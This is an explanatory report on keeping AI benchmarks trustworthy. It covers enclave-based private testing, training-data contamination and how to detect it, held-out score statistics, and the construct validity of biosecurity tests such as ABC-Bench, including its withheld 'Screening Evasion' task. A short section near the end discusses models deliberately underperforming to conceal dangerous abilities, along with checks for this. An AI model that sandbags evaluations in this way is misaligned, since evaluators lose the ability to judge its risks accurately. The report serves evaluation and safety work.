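The size of the model is a harder limit. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was the smallest model in its family, and the pilot's single H100 had 80 gigabytes of memory. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters would need 1,000 gigabytes, or at least 13 such chips, for its weights alone. The chips would have to exchange data constantly over encrypted connections. The report on the 2024 trial warns that the timing of these exchanges could reveal proprietary information about the model even if nobody can read the data. The pilot's team plans to try larger clusters next.

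Staff time may cost more than computing. Trask and his co-authors identify legal agreements, code review and coordination as the main bottleneck, though they do not say how many hours the pilot took. Small evaluators would find this work hardest to afford, particularly if every new model needed another review. A standard program for simple question-and-answer tests would help, because lawyers and security staff could approve it once and later users would only have to check that its hash had not changed.

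### Whether "double-blind" is the right name

"Mutual privacy", the term that Bucknall and colleagues use, describes this method more accurately than "double-blind". In a double-blind medical trial, neither the patients nor the doctors know who is getting the real drug, so their expectations cannot affect the results. This method doesn't provide that protection against bias. AVERI knew that it was testing a Google model, and its own staff judged the replies. A marker who expects Gemini to be safe may read an ambiguous reply generously.

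Evaluators could easily add the medical kind of blinding. They could mix Gemini's replies with those of three other models, remove the names and have people score them in random order. This would help whenever people judge the replies, with or without an enclave.

Trask and colleagues cite earlier work in which MedPerf, MLCommons' platform for testing medical AI, evaluated encrypted models for medical images inside the same kind of Google enclave. They believe, however, that theirs is the first use of the technology to protect one organisation's closed, "frontier-class" model and another's private benchmark from each other.

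### Breaches at enclave providers

Several companies now sell private inference, meaning access to AI models that run inside enclaves. It could let customers check a provider's no-logging promise. OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing private inference. If leading developers offered it for their best models, the university group could check the attestation and then send its questions through an ordinary API, without negotiating a special arrangement for every test.

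The record of the smaller providers shows how much can still go wrong. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, reviews recent problems at three companies:

- Phala runs models only in enclaves, but one of its servers was operating in a developer mode that bypassed the protection when an attacker broke in.
- NEAR AI's enclave hardware worked, but in early November an attacker exploited flaws in the company's software and ran malicious code inside the enclave. Volunteer reviewers had pointed out a missing password in August without spotting the full route the attacker later used.
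- Venice's servers handled an encryption key in a way that would have let an insider substitute another key and read the model's answers. Four volunteer reviews since March had missed this, including one by Miller himself.

These problems arose in the software and settings around the chips, and none required anyone to break the chips' encryption. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software underlying these services, and of no provider that offers rewards for reporting security flaws in private inference. These cases show that a company can advertise an enclave and still expose its customers' data, but they are little evidence of whether Google's pilot was secure, because it used different software.

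The university group should therefore use a program that sends questions only if the attestation matches exactly, including the setting that turns developer mode off. It should keep the software inside the enclave as small as possible and pay for a professional audit before the first test. It could also send only 50 of its 100 held-out items at first, so that a flaw discovered later would not expose them all. This would make the comparison less precise, so the gap between held-out and shared scores would have to reach about 15 points, instead of about 12, before the group had good reason to suspect that a model had seen the shared questions.

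## Finding out whether a model has already seen the questions

A gap between shared and held-out scores is one of several signs that a model was trained on a test's questions. The university group has to look for such signs itself, because developers don't always know what is in their training data. Anthropic, for example, first reported that it had trained Claude Opus 4.5 only on the practice puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning test. In November 2025, it corrected this in the changelog of its *System Card* (2025), stating that it had trained the model on a reshuffled mixture of the public practice and test puzzles. It then replaced its chart of public test scores with scores on a semi-private set that it had not used for training.

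### How questions get into training data

The simplest way for test questions to enter a model's training data is through a public copy. A specialist can post a question on a forum, or a careless user can upload the whole file, and a program that gathers web pages for training then collects it.

Developers then filter the pages for quality, which can make a leak worse. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of French and English models, tested four quality filters on a large collection of web pages with 35 benchmark documents hidden in it. The filters that made training most efficient also tended to rank the benchmark documents higher. If a filter puts a leaked question in the top 5% and the developer trains on only that 5%, the question's share of the training data is 20 times its share of the original collection.

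A test question can also reach a model through its developer's own logs, if staff turn difficult requests into training material without knowing that one of them came from a benchmark.

A model may also have seen a question's content in a form that a search for exact copies would miss. Somebody may have translated or paraphrased the question, a textbook may describe the same laboratory fault, or a company may have commissioned a thousand practice questions on the subject.

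A model that can search the web may find a question during the test, even if the question wasn't in its training data. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes search results that reveal a benchmark's name or question numbers, pages that give a question's context, and pages that contain both the question and its answer. For a hazardous test, the group should switch web search off unless searching is part of the ability it wants to measure. The model's searches could also reveal the wording of a private question to a search company.

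### What a leaked test does to a score

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on web text to which they had deliberately added copies of the MATH test, a set of 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. The models had between 34 million and 344 million parameters, and the number of copies ranged from zero to 3,162. The researchers trained a separate model for each combination of size and number of copies.

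With ten copies of the test or fewer, the models scored about as badly as models that had never seen it. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped to the maximum. The researchers then made two new versions of the problems, one with only the wording changed and one with only the numbers changed. The contaminated models scored almost zero on both, so they had memorised solutions without learning to solve the problems.

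These thresholds may not apply to larger models. One copy of the test is about 1.4 million tokens (words or pieces of words), and the largest model in the study was trained on about 6.9 billion, so 100 copies made up 2% of its training data. The same 100 copies would be a tiny share of the trillions of tokens used to train a leading model. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that extra training on fresh text weakened the effect. However, larger models gained more from the same number of copies. Even one copy made most of the models better at predicting the text of the solutions, although they could not yet produce whole solutions correctly.

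One inexpensive check for contamination may be to run a test at temperatures of 0 and 1 and look for an unusually steep fall in the score. Temperature controls how much randomness a model uses in choosing each word. In one study, raising it from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models but cut those of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, since one wrong word can stop a model from reproducing the rest of a memorised solution. Nobody has shown that this check works on large models, and it is less likely to work when answers are short.

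### Practice on similar questions

Memorisation would be fairly easy to catch, because it raises scores only on the questions that leaked. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, found a kind of contamination that is much harder to detect. They split 250 reasoning puzzles from the MuSR set into halves. They then gave Olmo 3, a model with 7 billion parameters and public training data, extra training on one half, with answers worked out by a stronger model.

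Olmo 3 had solved 66.0% of the puzzles before this training. Afterwards it solved 87.9% of the half of the puzzles it had trained on and 87.3% of the other half. When it trained on rewritten puzzles with the same logic, it solved about 86% of both halves. An evaluator comparing the two halves would have found almost no gap and concluded that nothing was wrong.

This seems to contradict the MATH experiment, but the models were very different. The small models could solve almost no competition problems, so they probably had little ability for practice to improve. Olmo 3 could already solve two thirds of its puzzles.

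The researchers also tested a more realistic amount of exposure by mixing 500 rewritten puzzles into 10,000 training examples and training three models on the mixture. On puzzles from the half that the researchers had not rewritten, these models scored 10 to 11 points higher than models trained without the added puzzles. For Olmo 3, part of the difference arose because the model trained without them got worse.

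The effect of training on test questions varies from test to test. Training on rewritten versions of the logic puzzles in ZebraLogic barely helped. On MBPP, a programming test, training on exact copies of some problems raised accuracy by about 17 points on those problems and only 2 on the others. A held-out set could have revealed this difference.

Filtering the training data doesn't solve this problem, because standard filters mostly look for shared strings of words. Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's data, which its makers had already filtered, and found equivalents of every MBPP problem and of 76% of the problems in a CodeForces programming test. When they tried the filters that several developers have described, no single filter removed more than 6.5% of the equivalents.

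They recommend a control benchmark, meaning another test of the same subject. If a new model gains 15 points on the university group's test but nothing on another organisation's test of laboratory fault-finding, it has probably learned the group's style of question. The model has to score well above chance on the control, since otherwise a lack of improvement there means little. Their control for MuSR did not meet this condition, because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on it.

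A gain on both tests may reflect real learning. Training on rewritten MBPP problems also raised Olmo 3's score on HumanEval, another programming test, from 55.3% to 67.0%. If the subject is hazardous, the group should take such a gain seriously, because a model trained on a thousand similar laboratory faults may also be more useful to an attacker.

### Searching a model for memorised text

Researchers can test a model for contamination without seeing its training data. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) used two measures in *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models*. The first, perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts a text, so a very low value can mean the model has seen it. For the second, they cut off a question and its answer at five places and checked whether the model produced exactly the next five tokens each time.

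A model can easily predict simple text it has never seen, so the researchers had ChatGPT reword the questions and measured how much worse each model did on the new wording. If a model continues 38% of the original passages exactly but only 22% of the reworded ones, it has probably seen the originals.

The researchers tested 31 models on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH. Both come with a set of practice questions that developers may use for training, and about half the models seemed to have trained on these. The researchers stressed that this does not imply cheating. They had less evidence about the test questions. One small model, Qwen-1.8B, continued 25 of the MATH test examples correctly at all five places tested. Trask and colleagues cite the study as strong evidence of leakage in roughly half the models, but this is true only if the practice questions are counted.

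The method may also fail to distinguish a model that has seen both the practice and test questions from one that has seen neither, because it only detects greater familiarity with the practice questions than with the test questions.

*Training on the Benchmark Is Not All You Need* (2024) adapts the approach to multiple-choice tests. A model that has memorised a question should give a higher probability to the published order of the options than to other orders. The study applied its test to 35 open models and found a high risk of leakage in the Qwen family on several benchmarks.

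These probabilities are often unavailable for closed models. The continuation test works without them, but it can reveal part of the answer key because some cut-off passages end partway through an answer. The university group should run the test only on the text of its questions.

These methods work even less well on reinforcement learning, now an important part of training, in which a model writes its own solutions and gets a reward for those that reach the right answer. Because the model doesn't learn to reproduce a given text, it may show no trace of having seen one. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, deliberately contaminated models through reinforcement learning and found that existing detectors did little better than random guessing.

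Their own detector asks the model for a solution, shows it that solution and asks for a different one. It compares how uncertain the model was at each word of the two replies. If the patterns are very similar, the model may be stuck on an approach that its training rewarded. The detector improved a standard measure of detection by up to 30%, but the researchers tested it on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. It also needs word-by-word probabilities, which closed models often don't provide.

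### Canary strings and public copies

A canary string is easier to check, because an evaluator only has to see whether the model can produce it. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of discrimination by AI agents, also counts near matches, since a model may have memorized the string imperfectly. The benchmark's string has 28 characters, so a reply with one wrong character is still 96% similar to the original.

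The makers of this test put the same string in their public files and in every private item. They argue that if a model reproduces the string and its developer never had access to the public files, the private items must have leaked. But anyone can read the public files, so it would be very hard to establish that a developer hadn't. A separate string that appears only in the private files would provide much better evidence of a leak. Reusing another benchmark's string also makes it hard to tell where a model learned it. *Reasons to care about canary strings* reports that many makers included the BIG-bench string in their own so that developers would filter out their files too. A model that reproduces that part could have learned it from any benchmark that contains it.

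Canary strings can reveal that somebody copied a benchmark file, but they seldom reveal that a developer trained on its own logs, because an evaluator's program normally sends the question without the string. The absence of a string is weak evidence that a model hasn't seen the questions, since a paraphrased or pasted question would leave it out.

The group should also search the web for copies of its questions, as SecureBio does. It should search for the canary string or a short harmless phrase, because pasting a whole question into a search engine would reveal the question to another company. A web search cannot find copies in private chat groups or a company's internal files.

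If the group finds a public copy, it can compare newer models with those whose training data ended before the copy's date, which cannot have learned from it. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) compares models with different cut-off dates to check a set of questions that its maker kept private until publication. Newer models are usually better anyway, so the group would have to see whether they improved more on its test than on others.

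### Freshly written questions

A model cannot have memorised questions written after it was trained, so its results on new questions can show whether it had already seen the old ones. GPT-4's results on recent Codeforces problems suggested that it had probably memorised older ones. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) points out that OpenAI had previously claimed there was no contamination. GSM1k is a private benchmark written to imitate GSM8K, and several families of models did worse on it than on the original, according to *NitiBench+* (2026), a Thai legal benchmark.

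New questions may simply be harder than the old ones. Xu and colleagues considered using recent examination questions but decided that they could not ensure the same difficulty. On a hazardous subject, writing new questions also takes up scarce specialists' time and creates more dangerous answers to guard. A held-out set avoids much of this, because the same specialists write all the questions at the same time and the group picks the held-out ones at random.

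### Comparing the two scores

Suppose a new model answers 78% of the group's 200 shared items correctly and 66% of its 100 held-out items. The gap is 12 points, but some gap would arise by chance even if the model had seen nothing. The standard error measures how much the gap would typically vary from one random draw of items to another. For two scores *p*₁ and *p*₂ on *n*₁ and *n*₂ items, it is

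√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂) = √(0.78 × 0.22/200 + 0.66 × 0.34/100) ≈ 0.056,

or 5.6 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the gap, so it runs from about 1 to 23 points. The model probably does have an advantage on the shared items, but that advantage could be trivial or very large.

The number of held-out items makes a great difference:

| Held-out items | Standard error | 95% interval for a 12-point gap |
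|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.1 points | −6 to 30 |
| 100 | 5.6 points | 1 to 23 |
| 200 | 4.4 points | 3 to 21 |
| 400 | 3.8 points | 5 to 19 |

With 30 held-out items, the same gap proves little because the interval includes zero. Increasing the number of held-out items from 100 to 400 narrows the interval less than one might expect, because the 200 shared items also contribute to the uncertainty.

A model can show a 12-point gap after seeing only part of the test. If it would otherwise have scored 66% on the 200 shared items, it would have missed 68 of them, but it missed 44. Memorising 24 answers it didn't already know would be enough to produce the gap. If the leaked items were a random selection, about 70 of the 200 had leaked.

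The test will usually miss smaller leaks. A leak that adds 8 points to the shared score would produce a gap outside the range of chance only about 30% of the time. The test also produces false alarms. If the group checks 20 clean models and their results are independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will show a suspicious advantage on the shared items. A gap is therefore a reason to look for other evidence, such as a public copy or a flat score on a control benchmark, before accusing anyone.

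The group can find out what a serious leak would look like by simulating one. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a test of medical advice, released 30% of its cases and kept the rest private. It then tested two systems built to cheat. One was an ordinary model that was given the released cases and the experts' recommendations with every question. Both systems did almost perfectly on the released cases and clearly worse on the private ones. None of the models in the actual evaluation showed this pattern, which makes wholesale cheating unlikely, though a model could still have memorised a few cases.

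The university group could train an open-weight model on 70 of its shared items, with their answers, and measure the gap. It would have to do this on its own computers and delete the model afterwards, because the model would contain part of the answer key.

Most models may do no better on a benchmark's public questions than on its private ones. *GIM* (2026), a test of tasks that combine several mental skills, estimated the ability of 47 model configurations separately from its public and private questions. The two estimates correlated at about 0.97, and no model stood out as doing better on the public questions. This is good evidence against memorisation, but practice on similar questions could have raised both estimates.

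### Making the two sets equally hard

The standard error allows for an unlucky draw of items but not for a biased one, such as holding out the hardest questions.

*MCP-Atlas* (2026), a test of how well models use software tools, has 500 public and 500 private tasks. Most models did better on the public ones, with gaps ranging from −0.8 to 9.6 points. With sets this large, chance alone would seldom produce a gap of more than about 6 points. OpenAI's models had the largest average gap, 8.4 points, compared with 4.8 for Anthropic's and 3.8 for open models. *MCP-Atlas* treats these gaps as a reason for further checks, not as proof of contamination. That seems right, because a gap shared by many developers' models may mean the public tasks are easier. The differences between developers are harder to explain that way, but each average comes from only a few models.

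The university group should start by sorting its items by topic, format and author, then draw the held-out items at random from each category. Otherwise, one specialist's very difficult questions could all end up in the held-out set by chance.

The group should then run both sets on several open-weight models that cannot have seen either. If ten of them score on average 4 points higher on the shared items, those items are probably easier. A 12-point gap in a new closed model would then leave only about 8 points unexplained, which is weak evidence that the model has seen the shared items. The group should repeat this check whenever it moves items between sets or replaces exposed ones.

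*NitiBench+* divides its questions into a released part, a held-out part and a reserve, with the first two designed to be alike. In tests of 13 models on the whole benchmark, no model's scores on the released and held-out parts differed by more than 0.16 points. A simple random split would very rarely produce such a close match, so future models' scores may differ by more even if they have not seen the questions before.

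The shared and held-out items also have to run under the same conditions. If the shared items go through a developer's API and the held-out ones run in a secure enclave, a difference in settings could create a gap in scores. Running the group's 60 published samples in both places would reveal such a problem.

### Whether secrecy keeps a test useful for longer

Truong and colleagues want makers to keep test content private, partly so that scores stay meaningful. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICML, seems to challenge this. It examined 60 benchmarks and found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private ones.

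Saturation is different from contamination. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to one another, and to the highest score anyone achieves, that it can no longer tell them apart. This can happen without any leak, because the models have become good at the task. If five models each answer 96% of the group's questions correctly and do as well on the held-out ones, the test is saturated but the scores may be sound. A contaminated test may still separate models but rank them in the wrong order.

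To measure saturation, the researchers divided the gap between the first and fifth best models' scores on each benchmark by its standard error. They used this ratio, *R*, to calculate an index, exp(−*R*²), which is 1 when the models tie and close to 0 when they are far apart. On MATH-500, a mathematics test, the top five scores ran from 98.2% to 99.2%, which gave an index of 0.92. On Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test across many subjects, the gap was 11.4 points and the index was 0.22. The researchers rated saturation as high when the index was at least 0.7, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached that level.

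That count depends heavily on the researchers' decision to replace the number of questions in the formula with its square root, which treats MATH-500's 500 questions as about 22. They did this to keep a few very large benchmarks from dominating. With all 500 questions, MATH-500's index would be about 0.14, which they would rate as low. They report that only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category when they used the full number, although the ranking changed little. The formula also helps explain their finding that larger tests are less saturated, because more questions mean a smaller standard error and therefore a lower index.

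The comparison of public and private benchmarks is weaker still, because only four of the 60 were private. If two of those four were saturated, the true share among private benchmarks could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%. The study also looked at each ranking only once, so it cannot show how fast any benchmark became saturated. It provides no evidence that secrecy delays saturation, but it does not establish that private benchmarks saturate as fast as public ones.

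Akhtar and colleagues are probably right that test makers should not rely on secrecy alone to keep a test useful. Hiding the questions prevents developers from training on them, but it doesn't stop models from improving. SecureBio withholds its test questions from the public, and leading models have exceeded its human-expert baselines anyway. A government may still learn what it most needs from a saturated test of dangerous knowledge if it wants to know whether models exceed a certain level, rather than which one is best.

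A group that does need to rank the best models can write more questions or harder ones. Distinguishing a model that scores 95% from one that scores 97% would take roughly 740 questions, assuming the two scores are independent. On a hazardous subject, it is better to write fewer, harder questions, because that leaves fewer dangerous answers to guard.

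## Checking that a restricted test measures what it claims

Suppose a model that has never seen the university group's 300 unpublished items answers 80% of them correctly. No leak has inflated the score, but the doctoral student suspected that the items mostly reward knowing the right vocabulary. If she is right, the group has measured vocabulary and reported it as skill in tracing laboratory faults. Keeping the items unpublished does not improve construct validity, which is the degree to which a score measures the ability or risk it is said to measure.

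A benchmark's makers have to assemble the evidence for construct validity piece by piece. SecureBio's ABC-Bench is a useful example because its makers published most of what a critic needs to judge its validity. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which AI agents use software tools to do practical molecular biology on a computer. Major developers have reported ABC-Bench results for their own models.

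### A stated risk, and tasks that sample it

A test's maker should be able to say who might do harm, what that person would have to do, and where a model could help. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting checklist for chemical and biological tests, also asks developers to state which results would show that a model has a dangerous ability and which would show that it does not. A developer that hasn't committed to such criteria can call a score of 60% reassuring this year and 80% reassuring next year.

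The risk behind ABC-Bench is that somebody uses an AI agent to obtain a dangerous DNA sequence. Its three tasks correspond to steps on the way:

- *Fragment Design* asks for short pieces of DNA that a supplier could make and that would join into a longer sequence.
- *Screening Evasion* asks for an order that suppliers' safety checks would not recognise.
- *Liquid Handling Robot* asks for a program that makes a laboratory robot join pieces of DNA.

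Biologists do the first and last of these for ordinary research, so Liu and colleagues print the instructions for both. They withhold the instructions for *Screening Evasion*.

They also set out seven principles for such tests. A test should measure abilities that an attacker could misuse, without spreading hazardous information. It should cover varied abilities, follow a chain of steps towards harm and let models use tools. It should also be scored objectively, run quickly enough to keep up with new models and include precisely described human scores. ABC-Bench meets some of these principles better than others. An agent can do most of the work by writing code, and the three tasks leave out many steps towards harm, so a high score is evidence about only three of those steps.

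Test makers also tend to write tidy questions. A specialist writing a question about a failed procedure will mention the important clue and leave out twenty irrelevant details that a person in the laboratory would also see. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data because tests built from images in scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday work. Tidiness can make a large difference to scores. *LABBench2* (2026), the successor to LAB-Bench, requires written answers and often makes models find information in files or by searching. Models' accuracy was 26 to 46 points lower than on the same kinds of task in the older test.

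### Agreement on the answers

Specialists can easily check an answer key when they know the answers. Few specialists know the answers to a test as hard as the Virology Capabilities Test, so requiring them to agree would eliminate most of the questions.

The university group could check its answer key in two stages. Specialists would first answer each item alone, then read the proposed answer with its reasons and say whether they accept it. If few give the proposed answer on their own but most later accept it, the item is probably hard and the key correct. If most still reject it, the key is probably wrong or the question is a matter of opinion. The group should publish the percentages from both stages. Agreement in the second stage is weaker evidence, because a confident explanation can persuade people of a wrong answer.

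ABC-Bench mostly avoids this difficulty. For example, a program checks whether the proposed DNA pieces would join into the right sequence, so nobody has to agree on a single correct answer. But the program can be wrong, for instance by rejecting a good solution its author didn't think of.

### What the human scores mean

Liu and colleagues recruited biologists with a doctorate or similar industry experience, at least a year of relevant laboratory work and at least two years of programming in Python. The biologists had up to five hours for each task and could not use AI. They received $200 per task and worked for 175 hours in total.

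| | *Fragment Design* | *Screening Evasion* | *Liquid Handling Robot* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts, average | 33% | 22% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94% | 78% | 100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 75% | 44% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91% (refused 28%) | Refused all | 73% (refused 10%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% (refused 58%) | Refused all | 90% |

The scores leave out attempts that a model refused. Each of the eight models tested beat the median expert on every task, except on tasks where it refused too often to have a meaningful score.

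These results do not show that the models are better molecular biologists. A biologist would normally plan DNA pieces with a dedicated design tool or by hand, but the test required a Python program, and some of the experts' errors were programming errors. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this may have lowered the experts' scores. Only nine experts completed the robot task, so the true average for people like them could be anywhere from almost zero to about 40%. However, the experts got more hints than the models, which makes the models' lead more convincing.

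A maker should choose the comparison group to fit the stated risk. If the risk is that a model could replace a missing specialist, the maker should compare the model with specialists. If the risk is that a model could help a beginner do something new, the maker needs to know what beginners can already do with an ordinary search engine.

### Reliable scoring and enough effort

ABC-Bench gives partial credit for each criterion an answer meets. This is fairer than giving zero for one small mistake, but a model could score 75% by meeting three quarters of the criteria every time and never produce anything usable. The score is therefore not a success rate, and multiplying the scores for the three steps does not estimate the chance of completing all of them. A benchmark's maker can prevent this misreading by also reporting how often a model met every criterion.

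When an AI model marks the answers, the test's maker should compare its marks with those of people. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that the makers of AIR 2024, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests, did this and found a kappa of 0.86. Kappa measures agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. A high kappa means that the AI marker agrees with people, but the people may themselves be wrong.

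A low score may also mean that the evaluator didn't try hard enough to draw out the model's ability. Liu and colleagues ran each task ten times, set the models to their maximum reasoning effort and revised the instructions until they worked well. The agents kept looking for an instruction manual that the human experts could read online but the agents' web tool could not open, so the researchers gave them a copy. Without it, the score would have partly reflected the faulty web tool.

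### When a model refuses

Three of the models refused every attempt at *Screening Evasion*, even though Liu and colleagues had written the instructions to hide the task's purpose. A reader who saw a score of zero might conclude that these models lacked the ability, but a low score can also result from refusal or deliberate underperformance.

Leaving refusals out of the score, as ABC-Bench does, solves only part of the problem. Claude Opus 4.6's perfect score on *Fragment Design* comes from the 42% of attempts it did not refuse. If refusals counted as failures, it would have scored 42%. The perfect score is closer to what someone could get by getting around the refusals, and 42% is closer to what an ordinary user would get. But a model may refuse some versions of a task more often than others, and the versions it answers may be easier. Benchmark makers should therefore publish both scores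 and the refusal rate.

Some refusals are also hard to count, because an agent may hand in half an answer and mention safety concerns somewhere in its notes. Liu and colleagues used an AI model to search the agents' transcripts for such cases.

Concealment is the hardest cause to detect, because a model that gives a wrong answer on purpose looks like one that doesn't know. The university group could use three checks:

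- It can test a version of the model without safety training or filters. If the score rises sharply, the original model was probably cautious.
- It can pair each dangerous item with a harmless one that requires the same reasoning. A model that fails only the dangerous items is probably not ignorant.
- It can give the model a little extra training on worked examples. A sudden large improvement suggests that the ability was already there.

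None of these checks is conclusive. The harmless items may be easier, the extra training may teach the model something new, and a model that consistently conceals its ability could fail both kinds of item. The report should at least state which safeguards were active during the test, as McCaslin and colleagues recommend, and should not describe an unexplained low score as proof of safety.

### From written tests to the laboratory

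The most direct evidence of construct validity is that the score predicts real-world results. For ABC-Bench, Liu and colleagues asked OpenAI's o4-mini-high to write programs for a real laboratory robot. A human assistant ran the programs and passed any error messages back to the model. The robot assembled the intended DNA in all three experiments. This is encouraging, but three successes are compatible with a true success rate of only about 30%, and the benchmark's other two tasks weren't tested in a laboratory. The model also did better in the laboratory than in the simulated version of the task, where it didn't always check its own work, so the simulated score understated what it could do with a human helper.

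The makers of most written tests need to know whether a high-scoring model helps a person do the work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested this with tasks done on a computer. Beginners with only the internet scored 5.1% on the Virology Capabilities Test, while those who also had AI models scored 27.7%, above the specialists' 22.1%. The study's headline figure, that models made beginners 4.16 times more accurate, is a ratio of odds. Accuracy itself rose about three and a half times across all eight sets of tasks, from about 5% to 17%. The study shows that beginners can get good answers from a model, but not that they could act on them in a laboratory.

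Active Site, a non-profit, tested that in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. The researchers randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One had the internet, and the other also had the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without their safety filters. Over eight weeks, both groups attempted tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers had chosen the models partly for their high scores on written biology tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test.

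Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. People with AI succeeded somewhat more often at growing cells (68.8%, compared with 55.3% of those without it). They also did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, but these results are not independent, because the same people attempted the steps in sequence. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

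The trial is good evidence that a model with a high test score will not necessarily make a beginner competent in the laboratory. It is only weak evidence that the models made no difference, because so few people finished that the trial had just a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

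An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory had the same problem on a smaller scale. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, gave ten employees two attempts at a harmless procedure with bacteria. Four of the five with AI finished, and so did three of the five without it. Staff also helped people who got stuck. The researchers recommend a task that almost nobody can complete without AI, since otherwise AI can't improve the results much. The risk, as Active Site's results show, is that people may fail with AI too. Romero-Severson and colleagues also suggest dividing the work into separate segments that everyone attempts, which would reduce that risk.

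### Why the beginners failed

It matters whether the beginners failed because they lacked practical skill or because the models gave them bad advice. Newer models can give better advice, but they may do less to make up for a lack of practical skill.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports a reanalysis by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. It focuses on a task in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a list before joining them. The original analysis recorded 56 people with AI as having chosen correctly, but only 12 of them went on to succeed, so practical skill looked like the main obstacle. However, many of the 56 had asked for wrong pieces as well as right ones. Laboratory notebooks showed that only 29 people used a correct combination and a suitable method in their last attempt. The success rate among those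 who could have succeeded was therefore 12 out of 29, or 41%, rather than 21%.

The models therefore caused some of the failures by often recommending the wrong pieces. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models released in 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. The 41% may still overstate what better advice would achieve, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory.

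SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue more broadly in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026) that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor defence. Their judgment rests on about 60 years of combined experience rather than measurement, but one result from the trial supports it. More than half the people without AI grew cells, which the researchers had expected beginners to find difficult.

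Britain's AI Security Institute has more worrying results. It found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. The institute also reported that beginners can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with help from AI. These findings do not contradict the Active Site trial, because writing a plan is different from carrying it out, and a beginner who succeeds with AI might also have succeeded without it. Chan and colleagues warn against directly comparing results from such different studies, and want future tests to measure planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure separately.

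### How to test the link between scores and results

A low score on a written test used to be reassuring, because a model that knew less than specialists was unlikely to replace one. Now that models outscore specialists, such tests can seldom rule out danger on their own. One of the Active Site trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), proposes running a large trial about every six months and using the results to check the quicker tests run in between. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, more than the estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test but less than the $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Time was a bigger problem than cost, since four people worked on the trial for over a year and four new leading models came out while it was running. The proposal assumes that a developer can tighten safeguards after a bad result, which is impossible once it has published the model's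 weights.

Even a large trial of this design would not show whether models with higher scores help people more. Participants in the Active Site trial could switch between models, so nobody can compare the effect of a model that scores 40% with that of one that scores 60%. The university group should randomly assign people to models with different scores and have them find faults in harmless procedures. If people with the higher-scoring models find no more faults than the others, the test is measuring something other than how much a model helps.

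The same approach works outside biology. In RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, 157 participants attempted cybersecurity challenges, half of them with AI tools. Cybersecurity trials are easier to run than biology trials because the work takes place on a computer.

### Reviews of many benchmarks

*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) presents BenchRisk, a method for rating benchmarks by how likely they are to mislead people who rely on them. The paper examines 26 benchmarks and lists 57 ways a benchmark could fail, along with 196 precautions. Each failure has a severity between 0 and 1 and a likelihood that starts at 1 and falls when the benchmark's maker takes precautions. For example, letting developers run a test as often as they like has a severity of 0.8. Refusing to run tests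 on demand cuts the likelihood by 70%, so the risk (severity times likelihood) falls from 0.8 to 0.24 and the benchmark gains 0.56 points.

McGregor and colleagues convert the points into scores out of 100 on five qualities: how long the benchmark stays useful, whether its results are correct, how well it covers its subject, how consistent it is and how easily users understand it. All 26 benchmarks had significant weaknesses in at least one quality. AILuminate had the highest average, 74, and its lowest score was 51, for coverage.

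On BenchRisk, the private version of ARC-AGI scored 52 for staying useful and the public version scored 9. Both scored 44 for coverage and 62 for consistency. The comparison cannot prove that secrecy keeps a test useful, because BenchRisk awards points for secrecy itself, but it illustrates that hiding questions does not fix a test's other weaknesses.

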